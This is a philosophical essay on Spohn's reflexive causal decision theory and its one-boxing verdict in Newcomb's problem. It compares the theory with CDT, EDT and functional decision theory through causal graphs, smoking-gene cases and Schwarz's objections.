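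It is odd to treat an ordinary choice as an intervention on the act. Schwarz describes a case in which random electromagnetic fluctuations bring about one-boxing. They count as interventions in the technical sense, but the agent has no control over them, and they don't depend on the agent's beliefs or desires. When people act on purpose, their act comes from their beliefs and desires. This favours Spohn's view that the arrow from B\* to B should stay in the causal graph. It doesn't show that an agent can set B\* at will, since beliefs and desires have causes too.

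### Free will and the causes of action

Spohn had taken a firmer line on the causes of action a few years earlier in *The Core of Free Will* (2007), which distinguishes two perspectives on the same act. An observer asks what someone will do, and can regard the act as fully determined by earlier causes. The agent asks "What shall I do?", and from that perspective the act has no causes. On this view, free will is simply a feature of the agent's perspective and doesn't conflict with determinism in the observer's. Spohn calls actions "the causal blind spots of the normative perspective". He writes that as soon as you start thinking about what might cause your own act, you are looking at yourself as an observer would.

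In a reflexive decision model, you predict your own decisions. Spohn evidently saw no contradiction in this, because in a note in the essay he refers readers to his 2003 paper, which already used such models, and admits that predicting yourself is not obviously absurd. In 2012 he tried to respect both the agent's and the observer's perspectives. The act has no causes in his ordinary model, but the shadow arrow keeps one part of the observer's view.

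A two-boxer could quote the 2007 essay against this compromise. When you stand in front of the boxes and ask what to do, the causes of your act are in the blind spot. B\* is one of those causes, and without it nothing connects your act to the prediction. Spohn would have to answer that the person acting can ask "What shall I decide?" just as much as "What shall I do?", and that anyone who asks it early enough should count the prediction among the effects.

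## Is it causal, evidential or policy-level decision theory?

Spohn takes one box but says he is still a causal decision theorist. This claim depends on how he removes the decision node from his graph. Removing it leaves an arrow from the act to an earlier prediction, and acting on such a link looks like the mistake causal decision theorists accuse their opponents of making.

### Removing the decision node

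In full, Spohn's graph of Newcomb's problem is

P ← B\* → B, with B → M ← P

The order in time is B\*, P, B, M. Spohn has a general rule for deleting a node from a causal graph. Arrows that don't touch the node stay as they are. If the node was the middle link in a chain, an arrow now joins its two neighbours directly. If it was a common cause, an arrow joins its two effects, running from the earlier to the later. (A further clause covers a rare arrangement that doesn't arise here.)

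The prediction comes before the act, so deleting B\* by this rule gives

P → B, with B → M ← P

Next comes truncation, which Spohn shares with the computer scientist Judea Pearl and which cuts any arrow into the act. P → B therefore disappears, which leaves

B → M ← P

This is the two-boxer's graph. Applied in their standard form, Spohn's own procedures undo his argument.

The shadow arrow avoids this because Spohn changes one clause of the rule so that new arrows between the act and the decision's other effects always start at the act. There is then no arrow into B for truncation to cut.

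Spohn writes that "we had no choice here", since the date of the forecast makes no difference to the causal structure. He is right about the date, but a two-boxer can also treat early and late forecasts alike, by drawing no arrow from act to forecast in either case. Suppose the predictor writes the forecast after the act, but still bases it only on B\*. If somebody forced you to act differently at the last moment, the forecast would stay the same, so the act doesn't influence it. The two-boxer only has to reverse the order of the two procedures, cutting B\* → B before deleting B\*, and then nothing connects the act to the forecast, whenever the predictor makes it.

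The order matters because it changes the probabilities that the agent uses. The full graph splits the joint probability into four factors:

p(B\*) · p(P | B\*) · p(B | B\*) · p(M | B, P)

Truncation removes the factor for the act. If you truncate first and then sum over B\*, the probability of the prediction is p(P), whatever you do. If you delete B\* first and draw Spohn's arrow, the factors are p(B) · p(P | B) · p(M | B, P), and removing p(B) leaves p(P | B) as the probability of the prediction. With his arrow in place, agents therefore use probabilities conditional on their acts, although Spohn himself warns that they must not simply do so, because that would bring back the dependencies that truncation removed.

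The best defence of the arrow is probably that B in the reduced graph stands in for the decision. If people always carry out their decisions, p(P | B) equals p(P | B\*), and B\* causes the prediction. A causal decision theorist who chooses between decisions would use p(P | B\*) without any backward arrow. The shadow arrow is then a notational device, and Spohn's theory is causal if agents choose their decisions and not just their acts. In *Interventionist decision theory*, Stern (2017) describes the causal decision theorist's conviction that correlations between what you do and what you cannot cause are irrelevant to your choice. Spohn can accept that if deciding counts as something you do.

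### Two smokers with the same statistics

In Newcomb's problem, leaving self-knowledge aside, an evidential decision theorist would also use p(P | B). Spohn's theory and evidential decision theory therefore give identical expected values, and at least one survey of the problem lists Spohn among the one-boxers who reason from evidence. Spohn replies that such correlations count only when the decision itself is the common cause, a condition that makes a practical difference in his smoking stories.

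Suppose smoking adds 5 units to your utility and cancer subtracts 100. Half the population carries a gene that causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers have the desire, and people smoke if and only if they have it. 30% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers get cancer. So 25% of smokers get cancer, compared with 10% of non-smokers.

In another population there is no such gene, and the desire causes cancer by some route other than smoking. Half the people have the desire and smoke, and 25% of them get cancer, compared with 10% of the rest. A table of smoking and cancer rates would be the same for both populations.

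An agent who follows plain EDT and goes by these rates abstains in both, since smoking is worth 5 − 25 = −20 and abstaining is worth −10. Spohn treats the populations differently. Where the gene is to blame, the graph is

gene → desire → smoking, with gene → cancer

The desire affects only smoking, so deleting it leaves no shadow arrow, only an arrow from the gene to smoking, which truncation cuts. Your risk of cancer is then the same whether or not you smoke, and smoking is better by 5 units. If the desire itself causes cancer, deleting it leaves an arrow from smoking to cancer. The values are −20 and −10 again, so Spohn tells you not to smoke.

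So his theory differs from plain EDT. But his advice works only for someone who can still decide what to want, because the 10% risk in the second population is the risk for people who don't want to smoke. If you already have the desire and merely resist it, your risk is still 25%, and abstaining is worth −25 while smoking is worth −20.

No published source compares the theories on all these cases, so most of the entries below come from applying each theory's rule to the case. Here, "standard CDT" means CDT applied to the act alone.

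| | Newcomb, decision before prediction | Newcomb, decision after prediction | Gene causes desire and cancer | Desire causes cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CDT | two boxes | two boxes | smoke | smoke |
| Plain EDT | one box | one box | abstain | abstain |
| EDT with tickle defence | two boxes | two boxes | smoke | smoke |
| Spohn | one box | two boxes | smoke | abstain |
| Policy-level theory | one box | one box | smoke | abstain, if your rule controls the desire |

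Not all of Spohn's sympathisers share his loyalty to CDT. Viger and colleagues also deny that they are defending an evidential theory, since they treat the predictor's record as a sign of a causal link that needs explaining. But they accept that if a situation richly rewards a choice that is irrational by CDT's standards, you should make that choice. Spohn thinks that a causal decision theorist who one-boxes isn't being irrational.

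### Poellinger's non-causal link

Poellinger doubts that the shadow arrow has a coherent meaning. If it stands for a common cause, and that common cause is again the decision situation, then the decision situation contains a graph with an arrow that stands for a decision situation, and so on without end. This regress seems avoidable, because the arrow gets its meaning from the larger reflexive graph, which contains only ordinary causal arrows.

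Poellinger's other objection is harder to answer. If the common cause is a fixed past state, you can't hypothetically vary it to find out which choice would turn out best. You can only observe the correlations, so Spohn's proposal stays "within evidential reasoning".

Poellinger's alternative is what the thesis calls an epistemic contour, an undirected link that represents non-causal knowledge. For example, setting a temperature in Celsius also fixes it in Fahrenheit, though neither number causes the other. Poellinger's 2013 reply to Spohn uses such links to reach one-boxing. In the version worked out in the thesis, the link joins the act to the prediction. Choosing an act cuts the arrow from the decision to the act but leaves this link intact, so by taking one box you also fix the prediction that you will. You needn't have decided early, and you can keep changing your mind, because the prediction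 is tied to what you finally do.

This is closer than Spohn's version to Nozick's original story, but its one-to-one link fits only a perfect predictor, not one who is right 99% of the time. A forecast can be wrong about the act, unlike the same temperature given in Celsius and Fahrenheit, where the two figures can't disagree. A two-boxer would say that the forecast was already fixed and that your act can only make it right or wrong. Poellinger concedes that the model wouldn't survive scrutiny as an account of physical causes, and offers it as an account of how people organise what they know.

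### Choosing a rule

Policy-level theories are the closest to Spohn's in structure. The best known is functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017. Roughly, under FDT you choose how every instance of your decision procedure should behave, including any copy or model of it that a predictor uses.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add a node for the agent's decision rule, which specifies what the agent does for each thing they might observe. Call it R. If we leave out a node for the predictor's method, their graph of Newcomb's problem is

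P ← R → B

This is Spohn's graph with R in place of B\*. The theories differ in what they do with it. Let U be utility, and let do(X) mean setting X from outside and cutting any arrows into it. Each theory maximises a different expected value:

- CDT: E[U | do(B), observations]
- EDT: E[U | B, observations]
- FDT: E[U | do(R)]

FDT leaves out the observations because you are choosing one rule for all of them. It also uses an unusual causal model, in which changing your rule changes what every copy of your decision procedure does. Choosing R leads to one-boxing even without this feature, and MacDermott and colleagues call the version without it updateless CDT.

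They compare Spohn's theory with a different variant, "updateful FDT", in which the agent chooses an act and takes observations into account. They get this variant by reversing the arrow between R and B, on the idea that choosing your act logically affects your rule. They say only that it "bears some similarity" to Spohn's paper, but reversing the arrow gives B → R → P, and deleting R from that chain leaves Spohn's B → P.

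A rule is still very different from a decision. B\* is a state of mind that someone is in at a particular time, and it can only affect what comes later. The difference matters in an example from *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009), which examines the idea that a decision theory isn't at fault when it leads to trouble only for agents who can't bind themselves to a plan. Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple. Each slice is worth taking, but she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many. If Eve can bind herself, she has an extra option, and under standard decision theory she should already commit to some finite number of slices, so she needs no new theory.

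Meacham shows that binding doesn't always get causal decision theorists the million. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, nothing she commits to now can influence it, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes even if she can bind herself. She should also take both boxes according to Spohn's graph, because she can't have decided before she existed. She takes one box under FDT, because her rule is the same whenever the forecast was made.

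The theories also differ on a Prisoners' Dilemma between two programs with identical source code. MacDermott and colleagues find that FDT leads to cooperation and updateless CDT to defection, because your rule affects your twin's only in FDT's kind of model. Spohn's 2012 procedure also seems to favour defection, because your decision doesn't cause your twin's and the shared code comes before both, like the factor X in Eells's graph. Spohn defends cooperation in some one-shot dilemmas, but he uses a separate theory of games to do it.

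If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, CDT, EDT and updateful FDT all lead to two-boxing, while FDT leads to one-boxing even when you can see the million. Spohn doesn't discuss this version. Presumably someone who was already decided, in Spohn's strong sense, would leave the $1,000, and someone who decides only on seeing the money would take it.

One clear advantage of Spohn's theory over FDT is that its causal claims can, in principle, be tested. His reflexive graph contains only ordinary causes, so you could get people to decide differently and check whether the prediction changes. For FDT, MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how to learn from observation or experiment what would follow if a decision procedure had a different output everywhere.

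Spohn makes some use of policies. His agents can adopt strategies that make later acts depend on what they have learned by then, but only strategies they can carry out. When he has lost his glasses, for example, the ideal strategy would be to look in the fridge if they are there and in the office if they are there, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where they are. He also allows agents to settle a whole course of action in a single decision, which he says gives his theory elements of resolute choice, the view that a rational agent can adopt a plan and stick to it. He admits that he doesn't know the right general rule for problems with several decisions. Newcomb's problem contains only one, so he can use the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility there.

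Readers on LessWrong have disagreed about how to classify Spohn's theory. In the discussion of *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, one reader worried that Spohn might be "changing CDT and calling the result CDT", but after reading eight pages thought that the theory could reasonably count as a version of CDT. In a separate discussion, a commenter argued that CDT one-boxes if you give it the right graph. On this view, CDT only tells you how to use the probabilities of outcomes given an intervention, so Spohn has changed only the graph. Another commenter called Spohn's theory an extension of CDT and compared his decision nodes to the "logical nodes" in Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT.

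Muehlhauser had drawn the same comparison in more detail. In both theories, the agent adds a node for their own decision process, separates it from its earlier causes, and maximises expected utility over its possible values. But Yudkowsky's theory uses a logical node, which stands for the result of an abstract computation. That computation has no date, so a forecast made before the agent's birth is a problem for Spohn's theory but not for Yudkowsky's.

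### Schwarz's two objections

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reads Spohn as saying that we should all bind ourselves to one-boxing in advance, even if we have no idea that we will ever face the problem. Schwarz treats FDT and Meacham's "cohesive expected utility theory" as generalisations of this idea. The reasoning is that if committing yourself to what successful agents do is such a good plan, you might as well use it as your standard for judging acts.

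Schwarz objects that we can't assume one-boxers do better overall. In a scenario called Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she has worked out that you would take two boxes in the original problem. Everybody should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but people committed to one-boxing in the original problem then leave with $1,000, while committed two-boxers leave with $1,001,000.

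If the predictors in both problems are infallible, a commitment to one-boxing gains you $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and costs you $1,000,000 in the Revenge. The commitment therefore pays only if you are at least slightly more likely to face the original problem. A commenter on the post argued that this condition holds, because people often reward those they judge to be trustworthy, while demons who punish them are rare. Schwarz replied that such cases look like Newcomb's problem only if people care about nothing but money or the like, and that people also care about integrity and their reputation.

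Spohn could accept the calculation, since he thinks agents should consider everything their decisions cause. But he also says that people are committed to one-boxing simply by being rational. If the value of the commitment depends on which predictors are around, rationality alone can't produce the commitment, because an agent would also need some reason to expect the right kind of predictor.

The other objection applies to every theory that recommends one-boxing, and Schwarz's *One-boxing and objective consequentialism* includes Spohn's "recent spin on causal decision theory" among its targets. According to objective consequentialism, you morally ought to do whatever would in fact have the best results, whether or not you know what that is. Suppose the boxes contain moral value instead of money, and the player cares about exactly what she morally should. Taking both boxes would lead to the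 better outcome whatever is in the opaque box, so she knows that she morally ought to take both. But one-boxing theories imply that she is irrational if she does.

Usually, a good person can rationally fail to do what is objectively best because she doesn't know which act that is. Here she does know, which makes the conflict uncomfortable. Schwarz accepts that the conflict isn't a logical contradiction, and adds that the argument works for almost any sensible moral theory, since nearly all of them can be stated in consequentialist form.

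Spohn can answer this better than most one-boxers because he can apply the same moral standard to the early decision. Deciding on one box before the forecast would lead to the better outcome, so that is what the player ought to do. The problem returns when she reaches the boxes, because she now knows that taking both would do more good, yet she takes one because she decided to earlier. Spohn can reply that she has no decision left to make, but she could still take both, and morally she ought to.
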